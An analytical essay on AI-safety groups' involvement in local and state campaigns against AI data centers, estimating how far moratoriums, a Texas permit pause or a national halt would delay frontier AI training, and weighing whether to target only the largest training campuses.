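At first, Alex McCoy led the left half of Humans First and Amy Kremer led the right. Brendan Steinhauser, a former organizer in the conservative Tea Party movement who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, had recommended Kremer because she could draw large crowds. She had led the Tea Party's national bus tours and denied that Trump lost the 2020 election. She also helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, but she took no part in the attack.

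The group went public in March, when dozens of New Yorkers with different politics met in a church hall, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Allen toured the South and promoted the stops on *War Room*, and the group held nine town halls in less than a month, Spitfire News reported.

The alliance lasted only weeks. Supporters of the AI industry accused Humans First of being a front for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that many conservatives regard as left-wing. The foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which has roots in that movement and is also Transformer's main funder, had given CAIS more than $10.5 million by early 2024. CAIS replied that "the less influence" effective altruism has on AI safety, the better.

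In April, Humans First became a conservative organization with Kremer as chair. In Transformer's view, the accusations played a significant part. Kremer says supporters on each side would never trust an organization that worked with their political opponents. Allen quit because he wanted the group to stay nonpartisan. McCoy helped turn the left-wing half into a separate organization and then quit as well.

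Humans First then concentrated on data centers. In June it announced a national day of protest for July 18, with 13 rallies planned, and Kremer compared the anger over data centers to the anger that produced the Tea Party, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). By July 18 it was targeting 120 projects in 37 states, according to The New Republic.

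The protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, shows how loose the connection with local groups can be. More than 30 people protested in heavy rain and wildfire smoke against a data center planned by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the protest, learned about Kremer's role in the January 6 rally from a journalist that day. Some progressives had written to Spaziani beforehand, worried about the politics of Humans First, but few of the protesters who spoke to Transformer knew more than the group's name. Humans First brought publicity to people who were already angry, but it did not persuade them of anything about AI.

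On September 12 Kremer's group set out from Texas on a bus tour called the Data Center Revolt. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the tour covered more than 8,000 miles and made over 35 stops in five weeks, ending in San Francisco with visits to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The route ran through states with close midterm races, which created a problem for Republican candidates (Talcott 2026, *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*).

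The group's demands were milder than the tour's name suggests. It wanted local control, protection for electricity customers, and an end to subsidies for technology companies and to eminent domain, the government's power to take private land. In Nevada, Tom Gaitens, one of its advisers, called the issue nonpartisan because "every one of us drinks water", but he took no position on whether companies should build on public land. Boise State Public Radio's *Conservative group calls for transparency, local input on data centers* (2026) adds that The Wilderness Society, an environmental group, wants a complete moratorium there. KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City* reports that at the 29th stop, in Brigham City, Utah, another adviser, Kylie Kremer, said, "we're not even anti-data center." The organizers there also said they wanted to put more guardrails on AI, not freeze it.

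CAIS got some of what it wanted from this. Amy Kremer has argued for AI safety to members of Congress, and she can reach conservatives who would never listen to a Berkeley research institute. But a company could meet most of the tour's demands by consulting residents and paying for its own power lines, and still train any model it wanted. Leicht's warning that popular movements lose sight of extinction risk fits Humans First fairly well, except that Allen never believed in that risk.

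### Joining, cooperating and staying out

Of these groups, only Humans First has clearly joined the campaigns. Kremer's reason is that technology companies have bought influence everywhere from the White House to county commissions, and that activists can't match their money but can organize the people those officials answer to. McCoy makes much the same argument from the left.

The Future of Life Institute and MIRI's leaders cooperate with politicians who oppose data centers but keep their own message. Ben Cumming, who runs communications for the institute, is proud that Bannon and Sanders both endorsed its recent declaration on AI policy, whose principles include keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Because the principles are broad, such people can sign together without agreeing about building data centers. Soares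 and Yudkowsky spent many years treating public persuasion as a distraction, but changed their approach because they realized they couldn't succeed alone, according to Transformer. Pull the Plug probably belongs in this group, since it shares the residents' complaint about consent but also warns of disaster.

The other groups have stayed out of campaigns against data centers. Trazzi said he wanted a demand that employees and leaders of AI companies could accept, rather than the largest possible protest against AI. Anthropic's staff would be less likely to accept a demand that also stopped their employer from building data centers. Felix De Simone, an organizing director at PauseAI US, wants to avoid the partisan divide that formed over climate change "at all costs". He said this before Sanders introduced his bill, but a bill whose House cosponsors are all Democrats would clearly risk such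 a divide. StopAI, ControlAI and CAIS have given no clear reason for staying out, and they may have other priorities.

PauseAI Global has explained its caution most fully. Da Rui and Fournes want politicians to see PauseAI's members as ordinary, peaceful voters. They point out that parts of the industry are trying to portray local data center groups as saboteurs or foreign agents, and they think PauseAI would lose credibility if people took it for a rebel group too. They also want to keep PauseAI away from general hostility to AI, which they associate with occasional violence.

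There is some basis for associating data center protests with violence. In April someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician in protest at data center plans, and far-left or anarchist groups have claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany. Fournes said in the autumn that data centers give the movement a "very physical, concrete object of protest". But he called direct action "extremely counterproductive" because it lets AI companies describe their critics as criminals.

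PauseAI Global's objection is therefore mainly about reputation. Da Rui and Fournes wrote their post months before the November ballot measures. The results will make it harder for the industry to convince politicians that data center opponents are saboteurs, so PauseAI has less to lose by appearing beside them.

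## How much would blocked projects slow the most advanced AI?

The evidence so far suggests that local opposition would delay frontier AI by days or weeks, although a long halt in Texas or across the whole country could add months. The length of the delay matters even to advocates who worry about their reputation, because a delay of several years would be well worth some embarrassment.

### Which projects the campaigns stop

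Campaigners do best against early, speculative proposals that developers might never have built anyway, according to *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026). Well-funded, late-stage projects tend to survive. When officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has 3,000 people, rejected a campus for Oracle and OpenAI, the developers sued and forced a settlement that let them build.

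A much larger audit suggests the same conclusion as the Saline case. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, compared every active restriction it could find with its records of thousands of projects. Tom's Hardware reported the results in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). Moratoriums cover areas with about 21 GW of planned capacity, but SemiAnalysis expects them to delay only three projects, totaling about 2.3 GW. New York's pause accounts for 0.8 GW of that. By comparison, the firm expects 38 GW of new capacity to come online in the United States in 2027, more than twice the 2026 figure.

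Most moratoriums do little to slow the most advanced AI because, like the November ballot measures, they exempt approved projects and often expire too soon. Michigan has 45 moratoriums and almost no planned capacity that they could delay. Brownsville, Texas, has one, but SpaceX plans to build on land that the city removed from its limits. One Pennsylvania township adopted its moratorium before the developer NorthPoint had filed for the exception it needed, which pushed local approval into next year. NorthPoint is still trying to build there.

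The bank Citi counted about 20 bans and pauses on data centers in December 2025 and more than 500 by October 2026, according to Kollmann in *From Micron to AMD, AI Stocks Crater*. SemiAnalysis says its forecast of American construction "barely moved" over roughly the same period.

The audit probably understates the campaigns' effect. It covers only formal restrictions, so it leaves out proposals that councils voted down or developers withdrew after bad hearings. Bernstein Research, which counts more broadly, says local and state opposition has "stranded" 38 GW of planned capacity, according to the little-known website Live in the Future. But that is only about a seventh of the 276 GW that ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) says is still in planning, and some of the stranded projects would have failed without the campaigns.

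Other blocked projects would have been late even without local opposition. Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of planned capacity to start up on schedule, according to CoinGape's *Goldman Sachs Warns Democratic Wins Could Threaten 45% of US Data Center*. Heatmap's *AI's Stumbles Are Tripping Up Energy Stocks* reports that in December 2025 Oracle pushed some of the data centers it is building for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labor and materials.

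### Where blocked projects go

When a campaign stops a serious project, the developer may build it somewhere else (displacement). The usual example is Singapore, which paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022 over concerns about energy and land. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, notes that construction continued in the region. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Malaysia now has almost 1 GW in operation, 2 GW under construction and about 3 GW planned, led by the state of Johor, just across the water from Singapore. Those figures come from an economist at the research firm BMI, quoted in 高 (2026), *白宫欲推“本土化”，地方选举却亮红灯*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

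Singapore is an extreme case because it is a small island with cheaper land a short drive away. Demand for computing was growing across Southeast Asia anyway, so it is unclear how much of the new capacity companies would otherwise have put in Singapore.

American counties are closer to Singapore's position than a whole state is, because developers can always move to another county nearby. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes developers who respond to local opposition by choosing neighboring districts with weaker protections, including one project that moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis. Masley adds that when one county rejects a project, others usually compete for it. Space is no obstacle, since he estimates that all the data center buildings in 2028 will together cover about as much land as Disney World.

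States can lose projects in the same way. Developers had planned 9.8 GW of data centers in New York when Hochul signed her order in July, compared with 36.4 GW in Virginia and 98.6 GW in Texas, according to Getlen (2026) in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*. A company that gives up on New York can look for sites in many other places.

Whether a blocked project is replaced elsewhere depends on what is in short supply. If construction is held up by a shortage of chips, electricians or gas turbines, as seems to have happened to Oracle, blocking a project frees them for another site and the national total barely changes. If sites with permission and power are scarce, a blocked project is much harder to replace. Goldman Sachs says some American projects face delays of up to seven years for a grid connection. A developer that loses a site with a connection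 may have to go to the back of that line, so campaigns against sites that already have power probably delay the industry more than campaigns against sites without it.

### Whether a shortage would reach training

Losing compute may not slow the development of the most advanced models, because a company can cut inference instead of training. Suppose campaigns leave a company 6% short of its planned compute at the end of the year, and that it normally splits its compute evenly between training and inference. It could keep all its planned training by cutting planned inference by 12%. If it had planned to multiply its compute by 2.5 that year, its customers would still get more than twice as much inference as they did at the start.

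Masley thinks most data center restrictions will make AI slower, more expensive and harder for ordinary people to use, while the training runs he worries about go ahead. He calls this "a bad trade from a safety perspective" because the models would keep improving while the public had less direct experience of what they can do.

Shifting computing power from inference to training has drawbacks, however. Paying customers help finance the next campus, and a company that turns them away may lose them to a competitor. Developers also use inference in their own research. AI agents write much of the code, and some training methods have a model attempt a problem many times and learn from the successful attempts. A company would presumably limit free users first, because it would lose less by doing so, but a large enough shortage would eventually hurt research as well.

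Training is also easier to move than inference. A chatbot needs computers reasonably near its users to answer quickly, but a training run can happen anywhere with enough power. ABI Research expects companies to run inference in telephone companies' buildings and on sites that already have permits, and to build large training clusters on remote campuses with their own power, on federal land, or in places such as Canada, the Nordic countries and the Gulf. The main exception would be a campaign that blocked one of the few frontier training campuses, since a company can't easily replace tens of thousands of tightly connected chips with spare machines scattered across smaller buildings.

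### Estimating the delay

The most quoted estimate comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. According to Masley, Narayanan thinks a one-year state ban on data centers would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked projects elsewhere. Masley doesn't describe the method, but a simple model gives some idea of what would have to be true for the estimate to be right.

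Suppose the compute available to AI companies grows g-fold in a year. If the companies start with 1 unit, they plan to finish with g units, so they add g − 1. Campaigns block a fraction f of those additions, and developers build a fraction d of the blocked part elsewhere in the same year. At the end of the year the companies are short by f(1 − d)(g − 1) units. Dividing this by g gives the shortfall as a share of the compute they had planned to have, f(1 − d)(1 − 1/g). Since compute grows at a steady rate, the shortfall translates into the extra time that companies need to reach their original target:

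delay in years = −ln(1 − f(1 − d)(1 − 1/g)) / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For example, if compute grows 2.5-fold a year and campaigns block 10% of a year's additions, the delay is about 5 days when developers build 80% of the blocked capacity elsewhere and about 25 days when they build none of it elsewhere. The growth rate and the 80% are assumptions. The table keeps both fixed and varies only the share that campaigns block. The first two rows use SemiAnalysis's figures. The Texas row uses SemiAnalysis's forecast, reported by Heffernan, that the state will have nearly 30% of the capacity due in 2028.

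| Share of a year's new compute blocked | What it corresponds to | Delay if 80% goes elsewhere | Delay if none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | New York's pause (0.8 of 38 GW) | 1 day | 5 days |
| 6% | All the moratoriums in the audit (2.3 of 38 GW) | 3 days | 15 days |
| 10% | Illustration | 5 days | 25 days |
| 30% | A year-long halt in Texas | 15 days | 79 days |
| 100% | A year-long national halt | 51 days | 1 year |

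The estimates depend little on the growth rate. Goldman Sachs expects data centers' demand for electricity to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, or nearly 1.5-fold a year. Compute should grow faster than that because newer chips do more work with the same power. But even if compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the 15 days in the second row would become just 18.

Narayanan's estimate looks low by this standard. With no displacement, the delay would be 5 to 10 hours only if the state accounted for 0.1% to 0.2% of a year's new compute. That could be true of a state where companies plan few data centers, but New York's share is more than ten times as large and Texas's is more than a hundred times as large. He may have had a small state in mind or think that AI progress depends much less on compute than the model assumes.

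The model doesn't account for these doubts, because it measures only how long companies take to catch up on compute. If better algorithms also made the same chips three times as productive each year, another illustrative figure, combined growth would be 7.5-fold a year and the delay would fall from 25 days to about 11. The true delay may be between the two, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. A single training run with 6% less compute would produce an AI model that most users couldn't tell from one trained with the full amount, since errors fall only slowly as compute rises.

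The model also counts a delayed project as missing for the whole year, although some may still be built, as NorthPoint's Pennsylvania site may be. Its figures for existing moratoriums are therefore probably too high. The model considers only one year of blocked projects, but campaigns could block projects every year. If they stopped 10% of additions every year with no displacement, and companies otherwise kept to their plans, the delay would grow from 25 days to at most about 42. It could grow beyond that only if the companies also scaled back their later plans, for example because they had less revenue or their investors lost patience.

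### Texas and the permits for 2028

The best argument for expecting larger delays is that the strictest measures are too new to show up in the audit. SemiAnalysis left out the halt on environmental permits that Governor Abbott imposed in Texas in September. According to Tom's Hardware, the law firm Bracewell says the halt applies to projects whether or not they are waiting for a connection to the state's grid. Developers have commonly planned their own gas plants to avoid waiting years for the grid, but the halt blocks this because the plants need air permits from the same agency. Bracewell expects the halt to last until the grid operator finishes a review in mid-December.

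Analysts at SemiAnalysis have become more worried since the audit. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) calls a prolonged permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to American data center construction. The analysts still think 2027 is mostly safe, because companies have already started building about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due that year in the 20 leading states. But they expect 62.2 GW in 2028, and companies haven't started building most of that.

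After the November elections, several institutions estimated how much of this capacity is at risk. UBS, a Swiss bank, said pauses could threaten around 30% of the additions expected in 2028, according to CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans*. Allianz Trade, an insurer, found that Texas, Georgia and Ohio have a third of the new capacity planned in North America before 2030, and all three have elected governors who want an immediate or conditional pause. The investment bank Yorkville Ives thinks at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centers face cancellation and another 20% could get stuck in long permit reviews, according to Qubit's *A demokraták félidős sikere megakaszthatja a nagy AI-adatközpont-fejlesztéseket* (2026).

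Allianz's 30% figure is the share of capacity in states whose incoming governors favor some kind of pause, not a forecast of how much will go unbuilt. Allianz expects the politics to push some projects into later years and friendlier states. Hinojosa wants Texas to make data centers pay for transmission lines, check their effect on the grid, end their tax breaks and give communities more say, according to Asianet Newsable's *Texas Goes Blue*. Companies could accept most of those changes. The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense* cites a New York Times report that she and other winning candidates want to make projects benefit their communities rather than stop them entirely.

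Limits on water use and rules that make data centers pay for utility costs might even help developers by easing local opposition, as an expert argued at an industry conference in Boston in early December (Owens, 2026, *Data center development in flux after midterm election results*). If Texas lawmakers take a long time to agree on those rules, though, the pause could last well into 2027, when companies need to start building for 2028. This is the most plausible way for state politics to delay the industry by weeks rather than days.

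### How investors reacted

Investors took the election seriously, but their reaction reversed within a day. Shares in Amazon and Microsoft rose by about 6% on November 4, the day after the vote, because some investors thought a slowdown would make existing data centers more valuable and limit the companies' spending. The next day, the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell more than 6.3% and lost $2.3 trillion in value, Qubit reports. According to Kollmann, an index of chip makers fell 10.2%, CoreWeave fell 11%, and Nebius, which also rents out AI computing power, fell 15%.

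Karpf's argument that local opposition can make investors doubt the industry's future looks stronger after that week. But investors also had other reasons for doubt. Technology shares had already lost a great deal of value in October, when quarterly results made investors question whether spending on AI would pay off. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics expects construction to slow for the same reason. He estimates that the major AI companies would need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to justify spending at this level, and he thinks they are "very unlikely" to reach it, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026).

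Falling share prices slow frontier AI only if companies then build less. None of the big technology companies signaled a cut in capital spending in its latest quarterly results, BMI's chief economist said, although most reported before the vote. BMI still expects spending by the big cloud companies to rise from just under $1 trillion this year to about $1.4 trillion in 2027. Allianz thinks those companies can absorb the extra costs and that smaller developers without secure power are the most exposed. An AI developer that rents much of its compute from firms like CoreWeave could therefore suffer more than Google, which builds its own data centers.

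### A national halt

A halt across the whole United States would be fundamentally different from blocking individual projects, because developers could no longer move to another county or state. If it blocked every addition for a year and nothing moved abroad, the formula would give a delay of exactly one year, whatever the growth rate. With the illustrative figure for better algorithms, AI progress would be delayed by about five and a half months.

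Purser doubts that a halt would achieve this, because companies would build in countries with weaker rules. She points to the Middle East, where forecasters expect capacity to triple in five years, from 1 GW to 3.3 GW. But American developers expect to add more than ten times that much in 2027 alone. SemiAnalysis forecasts just over 50 GW of new capacity worldwide that year, 38 GW of it American. To replace the American share, the rest of the world would have to build about four times as much as it plans to. Other countries might manage that eventually, but not in a year or two, so the displacement objection looks weakest against a national halt.

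The Sanders bill would also make blocked projects harder to replace, since it would stop work on half-built sites and ban exports of AI chips to most countries. On November 20, President Trump also threatened heavy taxes or penalties on companies that build abroad, though he admitted that he hadn't fully discussed the idea with his team. He wants the data centers built in states such as West Virginia, so he would oppose the halt itself.

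The economic cost of a halt would put pressure on Congress to end it early. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* says that limiting data centers makes some sense in the long run, but warns that broad bans would cut off the main source of American growth and that many people would lose their jobs and retirement savings. Capital Economics estimates smaller effects. It thinks AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025, and that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would take roughly 0.1% off growth. A complete halt would cut spending by much more than 10%. If Congress gave in after three months, the halt would have delayed new compute by three months at most.

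## Would it work better to oppose only the largest training sites?

Blocking an ordinary data center does little to slow frontier AI, because the developer can usually build elsewhere and AI companies can cut inference to keep training going. Frontier training campuses, the few very large sites where companies train their most capable models, are harder to replace. AI safety advocates could oppose only those campuses.

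No organization appears to campaign against only the largest training sites. Masley comes closest to the idea, saying that frontier training happens at "maybe a dozen" campuses and that restricting one of them would matter more than the usual local ban. To his knowledge, none has been blocked yet.

### The main campuses

Epoch AI, a research institute, uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the power available to computing hardware at AI data centers. Its figures exclude cooling and other equipment, which add another 20% to 50%. The 99 sites it covers total 15.7 GW, and the five largest account for more than a quarter of that.

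The table lists those five sites and seven other large American sites that are growing or under construction. Most of the plans come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and the rest from Globaia (2026), which republished Epoch's dataset in September. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Campus | Place | Chip owner | Main users | Status |
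|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, which now includes xAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | Operating, 1,246 MW; 1,531 MW planned by 2027 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | Operating, 1,037 MW; 1,925 MW by 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | Operating, 824 MW |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | Meta | Operating, 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Fayetteville, Georgia | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Operating, 636 MW |
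| Fairwater Wisconsin | Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Operating, 369 MW; 2,263 MW by 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | Under construction; 1,750 MW by 2028 |
| Hyperion | Holly Ridge, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | Under construction; 1,632 MW by 2028 |
| Stargate Shackelford | Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | Under construction; 1,400 MW by 2028 |
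| Goodnight | Armstrong County, Texas | Possibly Google | Possibly Google DeepMind | Under construction; 1,006 MW by 2027 |
| Stargate Michigan | Saline Township, Michigan | Oracle | OpenAI | Under construction; 988 MW by 2028 |
| Stargate Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Oracle | OpenAI | Under construction; 902 MW by 2028 |

Opponents have fought at least two of these campuses and stopped neither. In Saline Township, officials voted against the Stargate campus and blocked it until the developers sued. In Memphis, a long dispute over gas turbines hasn't kept Colossus 2 from becoming the largest AI data center Epoch knows of. So Masley is right that no campaign has stopped a frontier campus.

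Epoch's list is a poor test of his claim, though, because Epoch adds a planned site only once construction has started and the project has a good chance of being completed. If residents had stopped a future frontier campus before construction began, it would not have appeared on the list. The best place to look for such a case is among proposals that ran into trouble early, and the biggest of those was in Utah.

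### Utah's Stratos project

In the spring of 2026, O'Leary Digital, owned by the celebrity investor Kevin O'Leary, proposed a data center campus called Stratos in Box Elder County, north of the Great Salt Lake. It would have used nearly 9 GW, more than twice Utah's electricity demand, according to Kundu's *Mr. Wonderful's AI data center in Utah could consume 2x more power*. The first phase included a 3 GW gas power plant, enough to run a larger campus than any in the table.

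The Military Installation Development Authority, a state agency, backed Stratos, cutting its energy tax from 6% to 0.5% and giving up 80% of the property tax revenue. The agency moved the project forward in April, and the county commission approved it in May despite a public outcry. One of the three commissioners told a reporter that they felt their hands were tied, according to KUER's *Kevin O’Leary says he’ll shrink the Box Elder data center* (2026). Opponents then applied for a referendum and sued after the county's attorney rejected their application.

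The opponents had lost at every formal step, but the outcry reached Stuart Adams, the Utah Senate president, who also chairs the agency's board. Adams asked O'Leary to shrink the project by 75%, protect the environment and be more open with the public (UPR's *Kevin O'Leary agrees to cut the Stratos data center's size in half* (2026)). On June 4 O'Leary agreed to give up about 20,000 of the 40,000 acres, most of them around a waterfowl refuge. Adams said he had got everything he asked for, because most of the remaining land would stay open and the developers could build on less than 10,000 acres.

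However, the limit is in acres, not gigawatts. Masley compares all the data center buildings of 2028 to Disney World, which covers roughly 25,000 acres, so a campus on 10,000 acres could still be enormous. O'Leary did say that Stratos "will not be the largest data center in the world" (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary to scale back Utah project*). If he meant power, Stratos would have to shrink to about a quarter of its original size or less, making it smaller than Fairwater Wisconsin. But he may have meant only its area.

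Stratos is the closest example of a campaign holding back a frontier campus, but it is weak evidence that such campaigns work. Nobody had yet applied for permits, and O'Leary still had to raise billions of dollars. He mentioned five tenants, but it is unclear who they are or whether any would have trained frontier models there. Campaigners tend to beat early, speculative proposals like this one.

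The arguments that moved Adams were also about water, wildlife and the Great Salt Lake. O'Leary said much of the alarm rested on mistakes about land use, water and air quality. An AI safety advocate who opposed Stratos only because of what companies might train there would still have campaigned alongside people making those claims.

### Fewer targets, but fewer allies

The narrower strategy still has advantages. An advocate could say openly that a particular campus is dangerous because of the models a company will train there, without having to mention water. A small movement could also manage a dozen targets, while the campaigns against data centers involve more than 800 local groups. Leaving ordinary data centers alone would answer Masley's complaint that the backlash mostly hurts ordinary users.

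But most of those 800 groups aren't near a frontier campus, so advocates who ignored their fights would lose the allies who make the campaigns attractive. They would have to rely on people who live near the largest sites, some of whom want the sites there. Masley thinks training sites are often far from the angry residents who might block them, with Colossus in Memphis as the exception. That fits some of the newer sites, such as Hyperion in rural Louisiana and Goodnight in the Texas Panhandle, where the county signed a tax break for the project.

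The five largest operating campuses are in or near Memphis, South Bend, Abilene, Columbus and Atlanta, where advocates should be able to find local allies. But these campuses are already running, so opponents can only fight expansions.

Timing is a problem for the newer sites as well. Companies are going from empty land to a finished data center in under two years at the largest sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Every campus in the table is at least under construction, so a state that stops issuing new permits would probably not stop most of them. The Sanders bill would, because it also halts work on half-built sites. Without a bill like that, advocates would have to find the campuses planned for 2029 and beyond before anyone clears the land, and often before anyone knows which company will use them.

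ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* raises the related objection that a ban on data centers would still let companies build dangerous systems elsewhere or in the data centers they already have. The group wants governments to prohibit superintelligence itself. Its objection applies fully here, because the five largest sites can keep training models whatever happens to the others.

### One campus or several

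Whether opposing only the largest sites would work better depends on whether a developer needs its largest site. By the formula used earlier, losing a campus the size of Stargate New Mexico for a year would delay the industry by about two weeks at most, but it could delay one developer's biggest training runs by much longer. Since August 2024, the record for the most computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. If a developer couldn't combine several sites, having to train on one with half the record computing power would put it about seven months behind.

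Microsoft is working on combining distant training sites. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's internal numbers, so companies normally put them close together and connect them with very fast cables. The exchange is slower over long distances, so engineers have to let each site do more work on its own between updates. Epoch lists Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses as parts of one project, "Microsoft AI WAN", a name that suggests a wide-area network linking them. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* calls Fairwater a blueprint for "distributed supercomputing".

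This doesn't prove that Microsoft or OpenAI has trained a frontier model across both sites. But if training across sites becomes routine, a developer whose campus is blocked by a campaign will lose only that campus's share of its computing power, and the seven-month estimate will no longer apply.

It is also hard to tell which sites are training sites. Epoch AI says companies may use the sites it tracks to experiment on, train and deploy models, and that a single site can run many jobs at once for different users. Its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* says only that the campus is "likely" to provide training compute for OpenAI. An operator could use a campus for inference while residents are fighting it, then switch to training after they lose interest.

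### Where the law draws the line

A law aimed at frontier campuses would need a definition that residents and courts could check. Existing measures mostly use electrical power. New York's pause starts at 50 MW and the Texas pause at 75 MW. The Sanders bill in the U.S. Senate starts at 20 MW but adds a test for dense racks or liquid cooling, and it also covers sites of any size that run AI "at scale."

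These rules would produce different results if someone proposed two existing facilities today. CoreWeave's site in Dalton, Georgia, which OpenAI may use, has 28 MW of computing equipment and 12,750 advanced Nvidia chips. Microsoft's SAT14, in San Antonio, has 47 MW of computing equipment. With Epoch's usual allowance for cooling, they would draw about 39 MW and 56 MW in total. The table also includes an imaginary cloud site with ordinary air-cooled racks and no AI work.

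| Facility | Sanders bill | New York, 50 MW | Texas, 75 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave Dalton, about 39 MW | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Microsoft SAT14, about 56 MW | Covered | Covered, if regulators count cooling | Not covered |
| Imaginary cloud site, 100 MW | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Any campus in the list above | Covered | Covered | Covered |

All three rules cover every frontier campus, but they also cover many other data centers. Nat Purser notes in Asterisk that AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025, and that business and cloud data centers also use dense racks. The Sanders bill separates AI from other computing better than a simple power limit does, but it doesn't separate training from inference or a frontier campus from a medium-sized AI site.

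A 500 MW limit would come much closer to the frontier strategy. It would cover every campus on the list at its planned size and exempt most of the 99 sites Epoch tracks, which average about 160 MW.

Developers could respond by building just below the limit or by splitting up a campus. New Carlisle has 18 buildings, each drawing roughly 70 MW with cooling. If Amazon had put them in 18 different towns, none would have reached even the Texas threshold. To prevent this, the Sanders bill counts "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" under common control as a single data center. That might include distant buildings linked by fiber, but the bill isn't explicit.

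### Large sites are easier to inspect

Masley also thinks AI governance has been lucky that frontier models need a few gigantic campuses that give off so much heat. To enforce an AI treaty, governments would need to know where companies train these models. He argues that any pressure to scatter computing into smaller buildings, or into space, makes the training sites somewhat harder to find.

Epoch's work supports him. Its staff have tracked construction at an Alibaba data center in Zhangbei, China, without help from inspectors. In a satellite image from December 2025, they noticed what looked like snow in the fans of some cooling units and concluded that those units probably weren't running, because warm air would have melted it. But Epoch says that data centers below 100 MW are harder to find, and it would take 22 sites the size of SAT14 to match New Carlisle today.

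The risk that companies will scatter their training across smaller sites depends on what the advocates do. A few local fights would give companies little reason to scatter, since tightly connected chips train models faster. Even Microsoft, which has the clearest plans to spread its work, is building at sites of hundreds or thousands of megawatts that Epoch can easily see. A law with a fixed size limit is more dangerous, because it would give every developer a reason to stay below the limit. Yudkowsky's proposal to shut down all large clusters of chips would have the same problem, because governments would first have to find the smaller clusters that companies built to avoid it.

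However, no government currently inspects these campuses to see what companies train there. An advocate who thinks a treaty is unlikely could reasonably accept worse visibility later in return for a delay now, if the delay was long enough to matter.

### Approval with safety conditions

Advocates could also let a large campus go ahead if the companies involved accept rules on the models. This would suit the many voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll who dropped their opposition to a local data center when it came with AI safety guardrails.

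The Sanders bill does something like this for the whole country by making federal review of AI products a condition for lifting the halt. It would also let the Secretary of Energy inspect data centers, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on whether companies had complied. As written, those powers would be used to enforce the moratorium and the reporting requirements on water, energy and noise. If Congress also required companies to report the models trained at each site, the Secretary could refuse a permit to a company that hid a large training run.

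*Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests starting with local government. Its author imagines asking a relative on a county commission to add a clause to a data center ban saying that AI companies can't "ship untested models" to the county. The relative objects that this is a matter for the state, but the author doesn't mind if the clause is challenged: "I just want people thinking about what an 'untested model' is." The post also suggests adding a clause on frontier models to state ballot measures, since even a failed measure exposes many voters to the idea.

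One commenter replied that local bans may push data centers to places where the community can't apply its laws to them. That is a better reason to set conditions than to avoid them, because a county that approves a site keeps some influence over it. But a county would find it nearly impossible to enforce the clause in the post, since people there can use a model that runs anywhere.

A more serious version would require outside auditors to check a developer's safety work before a state approves a campus or an expansion. But the permit would usually belong to the site's owner, which may not be the developer training models there. Oracle owns the chips at the Stargate sites in the table, while OpenAI trains the models, and at Colossus 2 SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic, its competitor. A state would have to make the owner responsible for its tenants, for example by letting it lease space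 only to developers that have passed an audit.

Such a condition would have the most force when a company wanted to expand an existing site, because it couldn't easily move a gigawatt of equipment that was already running. For a new site, the company could build in a state without the condition, but a federal condition would be much harder to avoid.

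## Can federal and state governments override local opposition?

States can overrule their towns and counties, because local governments get their power over land from state law. President Trump can open federal land and loosen federal rules by executive order, but only Congress could take zoning decisions away from counties, and no bill to do so appears to be advancing. A state is therefore more likely than the federal government to override a local victory.

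### Who has to approve a data center

Most local fights are about zoning. A town decides what companies may build inside its limits, and the county usually decides for land outside them. Residents have the most influence at this level because they can pack a hearing, vote out officials or petition for a public vote. But a developer can sometimes change which government decides. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council rejected a data center after crowded public meetings. The developer revised its plans and is now building under the county's jurisdiction, according to the opinion piece *Voters rejected data centers. Washington should listen*.

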